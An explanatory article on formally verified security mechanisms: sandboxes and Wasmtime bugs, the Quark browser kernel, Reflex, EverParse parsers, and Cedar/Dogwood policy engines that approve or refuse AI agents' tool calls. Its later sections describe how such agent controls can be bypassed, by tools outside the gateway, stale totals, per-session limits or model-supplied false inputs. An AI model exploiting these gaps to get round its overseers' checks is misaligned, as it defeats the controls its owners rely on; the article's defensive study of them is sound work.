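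RLBox, a tool for putting C libraries into sandboxes, addresses this problem in the browser's code. It treats every value returned from a sandbox as untrusted and marks it as "tainted" in the C++ type system. If a programmer uses a tainted value where an ordinary one belongs, the browser won't compile. The programmer first has to write a check, such as a test that the width is below some limit. If the value is in memory that the library can change, the browser has to copy it before checking it.

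Mozilla uses this approach in Firefox. It compiles some of the browser's libraries to WebAssembly and then to native code, so they can't access memory outside a specified region or jump to unexpected parts of the browser. RLBox ensures that programmers don't forget to check the data these libraries return, but it doesn't verify that the checks are good enough. The checks must therefore be trusted, and writing them requires some knowledge of what valid data from the library should look like.

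### Isolation bugs in production in 2026

Production compilers still don't have proofs like these, and serious bugs continue to appear. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) lists bugs that large language models found in Wasmtime. It rates two of them as critical, both in compilers that translate WebAssembly into machine code.

The first critical bug was in Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, on 64-bit Arm processors. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34971* explains that the program could check one address and then access another, which let it read and write the host's memory. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, an advisory on the same bug, it affected only modules with 64-bit memories, and only if the host had switched off the default protections against Spectre, an attack that exploits how processors guess ahead. The link to 64-bit memories makes sense given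 the arithmetic above, because no guard region can be large enough to catch every access with a 64-bit index, so the compiler has to add an explicit comparison. The code then calculates the same address twice, and in this bug the two results differed.

The other critical bug was in Winch, a compiler that is used only if the user selects it. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34987* reports that the bug could let a program access memory outside its sandbox, whether or not guard pages were in place. Someone had demonstrated this on Arm, but it was only theoretical on x86-64.

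Two less serious bugs made code compiled by Cranelift read eight bytes too many on certain x86-64 processors. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-24116* describes one in an instruction that copies a number's sign, and Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34944* describes the other, in an instruction that duplicates a number. With guard pages disabled, the extra bytes could come from outside the sandbox, but the program couldn't see them unless Cranelift had another bug. The Bytecode Alliance also lists a moderate-severity out-of-bounds read outside the compilers, in the part of Wasmtime that lets modules exchange structured data (the component model).

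A checker like VeriWasm could in principle detect code that checks one address and accesses another, because it examines the final machine code. But VeriWasm does not support 64-bit memories or Cranelift's Arm code. The Bytecode Alliance plans to run its language-model searches continuously.

Researchers have also begun to verify Cranelift one piece at a time. Crocus, a research tool from 2024, checks the rules that Cranelift uses to translate its internal operations into machine instructions. For each rule, an automatic solver determines whether the instructions always give the same result as the operation they replace. Its developers applied it to WebAssembly's basic integer operations on 64-bit Arm, where it reproduced three known bugs and found two new ones. Cranelift's critical Arm bug of 2026 also arose in the step that chooses machine instructions. Even verifying every rule wouldn't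 prove that compiled programs stay in their sandboxes, because other parts of Cranelift, such as the one that assigns values to registers, can introduce errors.

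## A browser with a verified kernel (Quark)

Separation kernels and WebAssembly sandboxes can run almost any program, so their rules concern general things such as memory, files and messages. Quark, the browser that Jang and colleagues built, has an enforcement kernel written for a single application, with rules about tabs, cookies and the address bar. The kernel can therefore guarantee things that matter directly to the browser's user, but no other program can use it.

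Quark's developers call their method *formal shim verification*. A shim is a thin strip that fits between two larger parts. Lerner explains in a news release about the browser (UC San Diego, 2012) that the shim is a small browser kernel that controls the other components' access to resources, and that only this kernel needs a proof. The developers of an earlier browser, OP, also concentrated on a small kernel, but they checked a simplified model of it, and attackers often exploit the details that a model leaves out. Jang and colleagues wrote the kernel itself in Coq, so their proof covers the code that runs.

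### The processes around the kernel

Quark runs as several processes, which communicate through the kernel:

- Each tab has its own process containing WebKit, the engine that Safari and Chrome then used to draw pages and run their scripts. When WebKit tries to use the network, the screen or a cookie, a thin layer of Python code sends the kernel a message instead.
- Each cookie process stores the cookies of one domain, such as google.com.
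- The input process passes key presses and mouse clicks to the kernel. It reads nothing from the other components, so an attack from the network can't reach it.
- The output process displays the picture of the selected tab. The kernel never reads from this process, so an attacker who takes it over can't use it to influence the kernel.

The kernel writes the address bar itself, as plain text in a separate window. This looks crude, but it prevents the code that draws web pages from faking the address.

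The kernel runs in a loop, waiting for a message from the user or a component and then responding to it. When the user types a letter, for example, the kernel sends it to the selected tab. The tab redraws its page and sends back the new picture, which the kernel forwards to the output process.

### Requests from a compromised tab

Jang and colleagues assume that an attacker can take over any process that handles content from the internet, except the kernel. Suppose a user visits evil.com, where a page exploits a bug in WebKit. The attacker now controls the tab's process, can send the kernel any message, and wants to get into the user's account at bank.com.

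Every tab has a *domain suffix*, a name one level below a public ending such as .com or .co.uk. According to the release notes for UC San Diego's *Quark*, the user types this suffix when opening the tab, and a link to a different domain opens a new tab. A tab's suffix never changes. The notation h ≤ d means that the address h belongs to the domain d, so www.google.com ≤ google.com.

The attacker first asks for a *socket*, an open network connection, to bank.com:

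1. The tab sends the kernel the message GetSoc with the address bank.com and a port number.
2. The kernel looks up the suffix it recorded for the channel on which the message arrived. The tab can't pretend to be another tab, because the message doesn't determine the suffix.
3. The kernel checks whether bank.com ≤ evil.com, which is false.
4. The kernel replies with an error message and opens no connection.

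If the tab had requested a connection to www.evil.com, the check would have succeeded. The kernel would have requested the connection from the operating system and passed the open socket to the tab. The tab could then send and receive data on the socket, but couldn't reconnect it to a different address.

The attacker next asks for a bank.com cookie, and the same comparison fails. Even when the kernel allows a cookie request, it sends the request only to the cookie process for the tab's own domain, so nothing this tab requests can reach the process that holds bank.com's cookies.

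The tab can still ask the kernel to fetch a page from another domain. The kernel fetches it without attaching cookies and returns only the body of the response, so the attacker sees only what anyone without the user's cookies would see. Leaving out the cookies also prevents many *cross-site request forgeries*, in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request that another site accepts because it carries the user's cookies. However, a compromised tab can leak its own domain's cookies by encoding them in the addresses it asks the kernel to fetch.

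### The permitted sequences of system calls

The kernel's specification describes which sequences of system calls it may make. Jang and colleagues call such a sequence a *trace*. Reading a message, creating a tab and handing over a socket are all actions that can appear in one. Two rules define the permitted traces:

- The empty trace is permitted.
- If trace t is permitted, and r is a correct response to request q after t, then t followed by q and r is permitted.

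A list of cases defines "correct response". When tab T requests a socket to host h, the correct response is to hand over the socket if h ≤ suffix(T) and to send an error otherwise.

The first proof shows that the kernel's code produces only permitted traces. Its central claim is that if the trace is permitted at the start of a pass through the kernel's loop, it is still permitted at the end. The proof holds whatever messages the tabs send, so it covers every program that might be running in them.

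The second proof shows that permitted traces have the security properties users want. It deals only with the specification, so Quark's developers could add a property without returning to the code. Late in the project, they proved in only about 300 lines that the address bar always shows the selected tab's domain suffix.

The cookie theorems state that the kernel stores or retrieves a cookie only when a tab from the right domain has asked for it. *Tab non-interference* compares two runs. Let t₁ and t₂ be permitted traces that both contain tab T, and let T be the selected tab after both or after neither. Then for every request q from T,

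the kernel's response to q after t₁ = its response to q after t₂.

The other tabs may differ completely between the two traces, or one trace may contain no other tabs at all. (When the kernel forwards a cookie request, the theorem requires the same message but allows a different channel.)

A related theorem, response integrity, states that the kernel's response depends only on the request and the kernel's state, which only the user's control keys can change. In Jang and colleagues' version, a response permitted after one trace is also permitted after any other trace that leaves the kernel in the same state. A specification could satisfy this version and still let the code leak a secret, as in Clarkson and Schneider's secret-bit example. The University of Washington course notes *Quark* give a stronger version, in which the two responses must be equal. Tab non-interference already requires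 this equality for requests from tabs.

These theorems cover only what passes through the kernel. Two websites can still exchange information over the internet, and two tabs from the same domain can communicate through cookies.

People also have to check the definitions, because the socket theorem uses the same test for h ≤ d as the specification does. If that test only checked whether h ends with d, notgoogle.com would count as a subdomain of google.com and the theorem would still hold.

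The trusted computing base also includes Coq's proof checker, the code that makes the system calls, the OCaml compiler, the operating system and the sandbox around each process. If the sandbox let a tab open a network connection without going through the kernel, the socket theorem would be true but useless. Jang and colleagues suggest running Quark on seL4 and using RockSalt for the sandboxes, but they had not done so.

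### Speed and missing features

Quark's developers measured how long ten of the most popular websites took to load. Quark was on average 24% slower than a browser that used WebKit without the kernel, with slowdowns ranging from 5% to 42%. An earlier version was 12% slower. The later version draws a page in pieces, which requires more messages but lets the user see part of the page sooner.

Some of the speed came from exceptions to the rules. Facebook stores much of its data at fbcdn.net, which isn't part of facebook.com, so a Facebook tab would have had to fetch that data slowly through the kernel. For each of the most popular sites, the developers listed extra domains that the site's tabs can open sockets to. The proof can't check whether they chose the right domains.

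The kernel handles requests one at a time, which made the proof easier but means other tabs have to wait while the kernel fetches a page for one of them. Tab non-interference compares the content of responses but not their timing, so it doesn't rule out one tab signalling to another by keeping the kernel busy.

Other limitations came from using tabs as the compartments. A web page often contains *frames*, which show pages from other sites. A frame may need its own site's cookies to show the user's account, but in Quark it can use only the cookies of the tab's domain. Quark therefore doesn't support third-party cookies, and *mashups* (pages that combine services from several sites) don't work properly. It also lacks postMessage, a standard way for pages to exchange messages, because messages between tabs would violate tab non-interference.

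Tabs are also too large as compartments to stop some attacks. If a malicious frame takes over the whole tab, it can steal the cookies of the page around it and leak them in web addresses. Jang and colleagues propose giving each frame its own compartment and letting frames communicate only in approved ways. This would restore some of the missing features, but the kernel would have to manage each frame's part of the screen. Somebody would also have to write a more detailed policy and prove a weaker form of non-interference. Colouring visited links would need an exception too, because the colour depends on what the user did in other tabs.

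The kernel can't enforce some browser rules. For example, browsers let a page display an image from another site but restrict how its scripts read files from that site. The tab receives data in both cases, and only what WebKit does with it afterwards differs. Proving that a tab follows this rule would require analysing WebKit, which the design was meant to avoid, so Quark relies on WebKit's own unverified checks.

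Google's engineers met the same difficulty when they gave each website its own process in Chrome, a design called Site Isolation. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) explain in *Site Isolation* that the browser used to search a page for a word by looking through all its frames in one process. Now a privileged process has to collect results from several others without revealing to one site whether the word appears on another. Printing and screen readers also needed changes. The project took five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code. Features that combine data from several compartments therefore took a lot of work even without a proof.

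### Reflex: proofs without manual work

Writing Quark's proofs required expertise in Coq, and changing the kernel could mean revising the proofs. *Automating Formal Proofs for Reactive Systems* (Ricketts, Robert and colleagues, 2014) removed this work with Reflex, a language for writing kernels of this kind. A programmer lists the components, the messages they can send, the kernel's response to each message and the properties the kernel must satisfy. Reflex then searches for a proof, which Coq checks.

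One of their examples is a server that lets users log in to a computer remotely. It must never ask for a terminal for user u before the password component has confirmed u's password. Reflex proves this by induction on the trace:

1. It goes through the kernel's response to every type of message. Most responses don't request a terminal, so they can't break the rule.
2. One response does request a terminal for u, but only if a variable records that u has logged in.
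3. Reflex searches the earlier steps for whatever could have given the variable this value. The only possibility is a message from the password component confirming u's password, so the rule holds.

This search is practical because Reflex restricts what programmers can write. Responses can't contain loops, so Reflex can examine every path through them. An early version had a command that sent a message to every matching component, but its developers removed it because the number of messages had no fixed limit and proofs became too difficult.

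Ricketts and colleagues rewrote Quark's kernel in 81 lines of Reflex and reused Quark's other components. They proved non-interference between domains instead of between tabs, so two tabs from the same domain may affect each other. This made the browser more compatible with modern websites. Reflex proved 41 properties across several versions of the browser, the login server, a web server and a simple car controller. Most proofs took less than two minutes, and the slowest, non-interference in one version of the browser, took just under nine.

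One property of the car controller requires the kernel to send the airbags a deploy message when the engine reports a crash. Reflex can prove this property because the kernel sends the message itself. The proof does not cover whether the airbags then inflate, because that depends on an unverified component.

The automation also found mistakes. When the developers first tried Reflex on the web server, it failed to prove three properties. Two of the properties were false as written, and the third failure came from a bug in Reflex. A failed proof search doesn't show that a property is false, however, because Reflex can miss proofs of true properties.

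### Adoption by mainstream browsers

No mainstream browser appears to have adopted a kernel with a proof like Quark's. UC San Diego's project website, *Quark*, still describes the browser as experimental, and the latest version it offers is from 2014.

Mainstream browsers have moved towards a similar structure without the proof. In 2012, a compromised tab in Chrome could leak the cookies of every domain. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* reports that Chrome has kept all sites in separate processes by default on desktop computers since version 67. A privileged process checks that each request for cookies or other data matches the site assigned to the process that sent it. Firefox began introducing its own version in 2021, according to The Hacker News (2021).

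Chrome's rules also make more allowances for existing websites than Quark's do. Chrome tries to keep other sites' sensitive files out of a tab's process, but many servers label their files incorrectly. Reis and colleagues report that relying on the labels alone would block 20% of responses. Chrome therefore examines the start of each file as well and lets the file through if its type is still uncertain, which reduces the figure to less than 1%. The specification for a proof of Chrome's kernel would have to include this compromise, so the proof would guarantee less than a proof of a simple ban.

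Without a proof, errors in the checks can let attackers through. Reis and colleagues describe a bug in the handling of one type of web address that let an attacker share a process with the target site. In PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code*, Oskov lists other bypasses that Google had fixed, including some in the code for payments and long-lived network connections.

Mozilla included formally verified cryptographic code in a mainstream browser, Firefox 57, and Willison, in *Verified cryptography for Firefox 57*, credits Mozilla as the first browser vendor to do so. That code has a precise mathematical specification and, unlike a browser kernel, doesn't have to control what the rest of the browser can do.

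## Verified parsers for incoming data

Quark's kernel limits what a tab can do after an attacker has taken it over. A verified parser acts earlier, before bad data reaches the program. A *parser* is code that reads raw bytes and works out what they represent, such as a packet with an address and a payload. If every message has to pass through a verified parser, malformed messages can't reach the program behind it, and nobody has to specify that program.

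Parsers are often the first code that an attacker's data reaches. Programmers usually write them by hand, and mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022) describe one in Linux in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*. The file that reads TCP packet headers had been in the kernel for about 20 years when a developer added a missing bounds check in 2019. Without the check, a packet might have made the kernel access memory it shouldn't.

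*Language-theoretic security*, or LangSec, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language defined by a grammar. In a 2017 work cited by Swamy and colleagues, Bratus and others argued that input bugs arise because handwritten parsers recognise the wrong language. Bratus and others considered writing your own parser as unwise as writing your own cryptography.

This way of looking at parsers also makes them easier to specify. The language of TCP headers takes 279 lines to describe in the notation Swamy and colleagues use, while nobody could write down everything that the software receiving the packets should do. With L for the set of valid messages and U for the program behind the parser, the guarantee is

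for every U and every input b, if b reaches U, then b ∈ L.

A parser restricts the data that reaches U but, unlike a kernel or sandbox, does not restrict what U can access. If a valid message triggers a bug in U, an attacker can still take U over.

### From a format description to C code

EverParse, an open-source tool from Microsoft Research, generates parsers together with their proofs. The version that Swamy and colleagues describe works in three steps:

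1. A programmer describes the format in a language called 3D, working from a published standard or from existing code. A 3D description looks like a set of C type definitions with added conditions on the values.
2. EverParse translates the description into F*, the proof assistant behind vWasm, and generates C code with a proof that the code matches the description.
3. The programmer puts the new C code into the application in place of the old parser.

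The proofs come from a library of small parsers, so the programmer doesn't have to write any. One of these parsers reads a four-byte number, for example, and another runs two other parsers in a row. EverParse's developers proved once that running two correct parsers in a row gives a correct parser. The tool assembles the parser for a whole format from such pieces, and F* then simplifies the result into ordinary C.

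F* also checks the description for unsafe arithmetic. Suppose a format contains two numbers, and the second must exceed the first by at least n. If the programmer writes only "second − first ≥ n", F* rejects the description because, when the second number is smaller, the subtraction would wrap around to a huge value and pass the test. The programmer has to require "first ≤ second" before subtracting.

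Users still have to trust F*, its automatic solver, the C compiler, and the translations from 3D to F* and from F* to C. They also have to trust that the description matches the format they meant.

### What EverParse proves

The first property is memory safety. The parser never reads outside the message, and it writes only to the places its caller has provided.

The second is that the parser accepts exactly the valid messages. Write p(b) for the message that the bytes b represent, or ⊥ if the parser rejects them. Then

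p(b) ≠ ⊥ exactly when b ∈ L.

A parser can fail this test by being too strict as well as too lax. *EverParse* (Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2019) reports that many implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, wrongly reject values they don't recognise. The standard requires them to ignore such values so that later versions can add new ones.

Some formats also need a unique encoding, a property known as *non-malleability*:

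if p(x) = p(y) ≠ ⊥, then x = y.

This matters when a program hashes or signs the bytes but acts on the parsed message. Bitcoin, for example, identified each payment by a hash of its bytes, but the same payment could have several encodings. Someone could re-encode a payment so that it went through under a different identifier, and its sender might think it had failed. Ramananandro and colleagues cite an analysis that found about 30,000 such payments in February 2014, worth 300,000 bitcoins in total.

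Lax parsing can let an attacker forge a signature. One common format for RSA signatures fills almost all of the signed number with fixed padding, which leaves a forger very little freedom. Some parsers ignored extra bytes after the part they needed. For certain keys, this gave forgers enough freedom to produce a signature for any message by calculating a cube root.

The last property is that the parser reads each byte at most once, which matters when another program can change the message while the parser is reading it. F* enforces this by treating the input as a stream in which reading a byte uses it up.

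These proofs don't fully cover *actions*, small pieces of code that a programmer can attach to a description to copy values out of the message. EverParse proves that actions are memory safe, but not that they copy the right values.

### An 18-byte packet with a false length

Consider a simple format in which a two-byte length comes before that many bytes of data. In 3D, it looks like this:

```
typedef struct _Message {
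  UINT16 Length;
  UINT8 Data[:byte-size Length];
} Message;
```

An attacker sends a packet of 18 bytes, in which the length field contains 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. After reading the field, the parser has 16 bytes left. It checks whether

Length ≤ 18 − 2,

and since 65,535 is greater than 16, it rejects the packet.

Suppose a handwritten program leaves out this check and has to send the data back to the sender. It copies 65,535 bytes, 16 from the packet and 65,519 from whatever is next in memory, possibly including passwords or keys. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library, was a mistake of this kind. According to Ramananandro and colleagues, it may have affected up to 55% of the most popular websites.

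Another programmer might include the check but write it as 2 + Length ≤ 18. In a 16-bit variable, the sum wraps around to 1 and the packet passes. Native Client's runtime had the same mistake. EverParse's generated C code instead subtracts the current position from the input's length. The proof shows that the position never exceeds the length, so the subtraction can't wrap around.

A correct check can still fail to protect a program that shares memory with an attacker. For example, the attacker can set a packet's length field to 16, which passes the check, and then change it to 65,535 before the program reads it again to copy the data. A parser that reads each byte only once uses the same value for the check and the copy. The attacker gains nothing by changing a byte before that single read, because the packet could have contained the new value from the start.

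If the length is 10, the parser accepts the message and returns position 12 as its end. The caller then has to decide what to do with the remaining six bytes. Ignoring those bytes isn't always safe, as the forged signatures show.

### Use in Windows and measured speed

In 2019, Ramananandro and colleagues used an earlier description language to generate parsers for TLS and for Bitcoin blocks. The table compares these with two of the formats Swamy and colleagues described in 3D.

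| Format | Lines of description | Lines of generated C |
|---|---|---|
| TLS, all versions from 1.0 to 1.3 | 1,601 | 192,229 |
| Bitcoin blocks | 31 | 1,344 |
| Hyper-V virtual switch | 5,026 | 22,393 |
| TCP headers | 279 | 1,689 |

The Bitcoin parser checked blocks about 30 times as fast as Bitcoin's own software. The comparison favors EverParse because Bitcoin's software also builds data structures for later use, and Ramananandro and colleagues don't claim that the result represents real use. In miTLS, an implementation of TLS in F*, switching to EverParse raised the number of web requests served per second from 49.8 to 53.3.

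The largest deployment described in these papers is in Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. Its virtual switch passes network packets between customers' virtual machines and the network card. The switch runs in the host's kernel, so a hostile virtual machine could exploit a parsing bug to take over the host. Microsoft's engineers described nearly 100 message types from four protocols and replaced the handwritten parsers with generated ones.

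The new parsers also had to check every message, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. In some settings, the driver inside the virtual machine treats the host as untrusted too. Its code for handling one protocol's incoming messages was scattered, so the engineers first had to bring it together in two places.

Microsoft allowed the new parsers to add at most 2% to the processor time per byte. Swamy and colleagues report that the parsers met this limit and were sometimes slightly faster than the old code, because they no longer needed to copy some of the data first. A separate security team reviewed the code, and *fuzzing*, which runs a program on many generated inputs, found no bugs in the parsers. Several of the fuzzing tools stopped being useful for testing the rest of the switch, because the parsers rejected every input they sent.

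Microsoft has not published the detailed measurements or the security reviews, so outsiders can't check these results. But the company has kept using the parsers. In *EverParse*, a talk for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Ramananandro reports that they now check every network packet passing through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and the Azure cloud. Other parts of Windows networking have adopted EverParse too.

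Swamy and colleagues also caution that verified parsing gives no end-to-end guarantee about the virtual switch. One of the switch's messages was hard to describe because it contains two lists, and each entry in the first determines how many entries in the second belong to it. The engineers had to write actions that keep a running count, which made it harder to tell whether the description itself was right.

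### Nested data and signed messages

Unlike the Hyper-V formats, many formats allow unlimited nesting. CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON, allows lists inside lists to any depth. A parser that calls itself for each inner list uses more memory at each level, so an attacker can exhaust its memory with a deeply nested message.

Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues avoid this in *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) by counting the items left to read. The parser starts with a count of 1, for the one item it expects. Whenever it reads an item, it subtracts 1 and adds the number of items directly inside. For a list of two numbers, the count goes from 1 to 2, then to 1, then to 0, when the message is complete. The parser needs only this count, however deep the nesting. The formal proof doesn't cover the limit on memory, but the code has no functions that call themselves.

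CBOR also allows several encodings of the same data. The number 5 can take one, two, three, five or nine bytes, and the entries of a map (a set of keys with their values) can come in any order. A stricter version of CBOR requires the shortest form of each number and a fixed order of keys. The 2025 work includes the first proof that this version gives every item a unique encoding.

The resulting library took 3.3 microseconds to check and read a small record, compared with 1.9 and 3.8 for two unverified libraries. It looked up entries in a large map about twice as fast as they did, but took 4.9 seconds to read a list of lists with 100 million numbers, while the others took less than 3. It doesn't support fractional numbers, and it rejects any message that doesn't use the strict encoding, even if the sender's standard permits that message.

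Researchers have since extended this work to other formats. *VUPER* (2026) presents a verified parser for ASN.1 UPER, an encoding that packs data bit by bit, and shows why a proof of non-malleability needs care. Suppose a program writes messages in one encoding near the start of a buffer and in another everywhere else, and the parser makes the same switch. Each message parses back correctly at any position but has two encodings. Ruling this out also requires a proof that the encoding doesn't depend on the position.

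### When the description is the problem

A parser can be correct only relative to a description of the format, and some messages don't contain all the information needed to interpret them. In older versions of TLS, a server sends a message whose layout depends on the key-exchange method the two sides have chosen, but the message doesn't identify that method. Ramananandro and colleagues (2019) cite a report of a practical attack in which a message meant for one method is read as if it belonged to another. EverParse can generate a parser for such a message if the application supplies the method, but the guarantee holds only if that method is the right one.

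Other formats have no agreed definition. DARPA's SafeDocs programme addressed this problem for electronic documents, especially PDF. PDF has a published standard, but PDF readers also open many files that break it, because users expect slightly damaged files to open. Different readers may repair the same file differently, so a proof that a parser accepts the right files would mean little until people agreed on which files are valid. Developers have generated PDF parsers with Daedalus, a format language, but according to a 2025 paper by Ramananandro and colleagues, these parsers have no formal proof.

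COSE, a standard for signing CBOR messages, defines its formats in prose and adds a machine-readable description. The same researchers found that the two contradict each other, because the description allowed two fields to appear together although the prose forbids it. A parser generated from that description would have matched it exactly and still accepted invalid messages.

Two parsers can also disagree about a message that both accept. Suppose a payment request contains the key "amount" twice, first with 10 and then with 1,000. If the program that approves payments reads the first value and the program that makes them reads the second, 1,000 is paid when only 10 was approved. The verified CBOR library rejects duplicate keys, but this helps only if both programs use its results instead of parsing the message again.

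Developers can look for such disagreements by running two parsers on the same inputs. *CBCL* (2026) describes a message language for AI agents that has two parsers, one extracted from proofs in the proof assistant Lean and one written in Rust. Its developers test the Rust parser against the verified one, which can reveal differences but can't rule them out.

People still write descriptions by hand, and Ramananandro presents an attempt to automate this with language models. In 3DGen, AI agents draft a 3D description from a standard's text or from old code. Other tools generate test packets and compare which ones the new and old parsers accept. EverParse generates a memory-safe parser from whatever description the agents write, but the description may still be wrong, so Ramananandro says people need to review it. Matching the old parser is also a poor test wherever the old parser was wrong.

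A valid message can still be a harmful command or, without authentication like the helicopter's, come from the wrong sender. Developers usually leave access checks to code that runs after the parser. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) proposes writing the access rules into the format description, so that the parser accepts only authorised requests. The proposal is for web requests, which are text, so it needs a verified program to prepare them for EverParse's binary formats. The approach best suits rules that depend on a single request. A rule such as "no network send after reading the secret file" also requires a record of earlier actions.

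## Policy engines that approve or refuse each action

A parser can check that a refund request is well formed, but a *policy engine* decides whether the program that sent it is allowed to give the refund. The engine receives a description of who wants to do what, to which object and in what context, and returns "allow" or "deny". Like a reference monitor, it can control an application that nobody has specified.

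AI agents are an application of this kind. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker (2026) describes an agent as running models and tools in a loop. The tools are functions that do things like look up an order or issue a refund. A language model chooses which tools to call, and nobody can list its correct choices in advance. But the model can act only through the program that calls the tools for it. According to *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, in which AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes one of its services, the checks belong in that program.

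Three objects have to work together:

- The **engine** applies rules to requests. Its developers can prove it correct once, for all applications.
- The **policy** is the set of rules. Each application's owner writes a new one.
- The **hook** is the code that sends every proposed action to the engine and carries out only the actions that the engine allows.

With Π for the policy, the guarantee is

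for every U and every action a that U proposes, if a takes effect, then Π(a) = allow.

A proof about the engine establishes this only if the hook catches every action. The proof also doesn't show that Π is the policy the owner wanted.

### How Cedar reaches a decision

Cedar is an open-source policy language and engine from AWS. A Cedar request names a principal (the user or program making the request), an action and a resource, and includes a context with further details such as the amount of a refund. A policy consists of "permit" and "forbid" rules. For a request q,

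decision(q) = allow exactly when some permit rule matches q and no forbid rule matches q.

The engine refuses any action that no rule covers (*default deny*). A forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. The engine allows a $300 refund after 30 days. It denies the same refund after 120 days because the forbid rule matches, and it denies a $600 refund at any time because no permit rule matches. Cedar's rules can't contain loops or store anything, so every decision finishes and the same request always gets the same answer.

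The policy engine can make the wrong decision if the data in the request is wrong. AWS points out that a customer's tier, such as "Gold", comes from a login token that the language model can't alter, while the tool's inputs come from the model. In the 90-day rule, the order date is one of those inputs. If the model supplies the wrong date, the engine may allow a refund that the owner meant to forbid, even though it applies the rule correctly. The owner could avoid this by having trusted code look up the date in the shop's records.

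In AWS's service, the hook is a gateway between the agent and its remote tools. Once the owner attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that the policy doesn't permit and hides from the model any tool that the policy would always refuse. The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also had a command line and the password to the payment system, it could issue refunds without sending the engine a request. Meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor run on every reference therefore depends on how the owner connects the agent to its tools.

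### What the Cedar proofs cover

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and proved properties of the model. One property concerns the *validator*, which checks a policy before use and rules out certain errors, such as references to inputs that don't exist. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report in *How We Built Cedar* that they found and fixed four bugs while modelling the validator and proving it sound.

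Customers use a separate engine written in Rust. The developers test it against the Lean model by running both on randomly generated inputs, a method called *differential random testing*. For Rust code that has no Lean model, they test directly whether the code has the properties they expect.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The Lean model has the stated properties | Machine-checked proof |
| The Rust engine gives the same answers as the model | Random testing |
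| The policy expresses what its owner wants | Human review and automated analysis of particular questions |
| Every action goes through the engine | The design of the application around it |

Cedar's assurance is therefore weaker than seL4's, whose correctness proof covers the C code. Disselkoen and colleagues describe the alternative of also writing the full-featured engine in Lean and proving it equivalent to the model.

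### Checking a policy before anyone uses it

Because Cedar's rules have no loops or memory, a program can translate them into logical formulas and let an automatic solver answer questions about all possible requests. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, designed the language so that this translation is exact. For example, an owner who tidies up a policy can ask whether the new version makes the same decisions as the old one:

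for every request q, decision_old(q) = decision_new(q).

AWS gives an example of a change that is easy to misread. A shop permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception to "unless the order contains limited-edition products and has more than 200 items". The extra condition narrows the exception, so the policy now permits more, even though the change looks like a restriction. An order of 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old policy would have refused. The analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive for discounts and unchanged for refunds.

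The analysis also detects rules that can't do what their author intended. In one of AWS's examples, the author wrote "and" instead of "or", so the rule permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum, which is impossible. Another rule permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, so it applies to every order. The analysis can also find conflicts between rules. If one rule permits Gold customers' refunds below $100 and another forbids their refunds below $500, Gold customers get no refunds. AWS runs such checks when an owner attaches a policy to a gateway. If the checks find an error, AWS rejects the policy and explains why.

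### Fifty refunds of $100

Suppose a shop's owner lets an agent give refunds of up to $100 each. The agent gives 50 refunds of $100, and the policy engine correctly approves every one, so the shop pays out $5,000. Lowering the limit to $10 wouldn't solve the problem, since 500 refunds of $10 add up to the same amount. The owner needs a limit on the total, and an engine that checks each request alone can't enforce one.

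The engine therefore needs a memory of past actions. Let S be the total refunded so far today. The owner can allow a refund of x dollars exactly when

x ≤ 100 and S + x ≤ 1,000.

The engine then allows the first ten refunds of $100 and refuses the eleventh, which would bring the total to $1,100. This is a security automaton with S as its state.

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds such a memory to Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that a Dogwood rule can depend on whether something happened within a period, how many times it happened, or what the amounts add up to. Dogwood's interpreter calculates these values from a log of past events and adds them to the request's context, and Cedar then decides as usual. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if someone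 approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the past hour.

The engine's memory can be out of date when it checks a request. In AWS's example, as InfoQ reports it, an owner limits transfers to $5,000 in total and the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the policy adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the engine checks each request, so the engine allows all three and $6,000 leaves the account. Changing one word in the policy makes it add up requests instead, and the engine then refuses the third.

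The limit also applies only within a single session, because AWS keeps a separate history for each one. A new session starts from zero, so a limit of $1,000 per session still allows payouts of $5,000 across five sessions. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so an owner who wants a daily limit has to make sure that trusted code decides when a session starts.

Cedar's automated analysis does not work on policies with Dogwood's time-based conditions, which is the reason AWS gives for making Dogwood a separate language. Each decision can also take longer as the event log grows. In its own service, AWS allows at most 25 time-based policies per engine and limits each condition to the previous 24 hours. The event log becomes part of the trusted computing base, because a missing event or a false timestamp can change the engine's decision. AWS offers Dogwood in its agent service but warns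 that the published interpreter is only for trying out the language.

### Labels that follow the data

Counting and adding work well for refunds but less well for secrets, because an agent can copy a secret from one file to another. Tether, the monitor from Sistla and colleagues mentioned earlier, handles this by updating its file labels as data moves.

Suppose an agent may read a company's inventory, which is labelled "Sensitive", but may upload only public files. It runs three commands:

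1. It uploads a status report. The report is public, so Tether allows this.
2. It copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, and changes the report's label to "Sensitive".
3. It runs the first command again. Tether refuses, although the command is identical.

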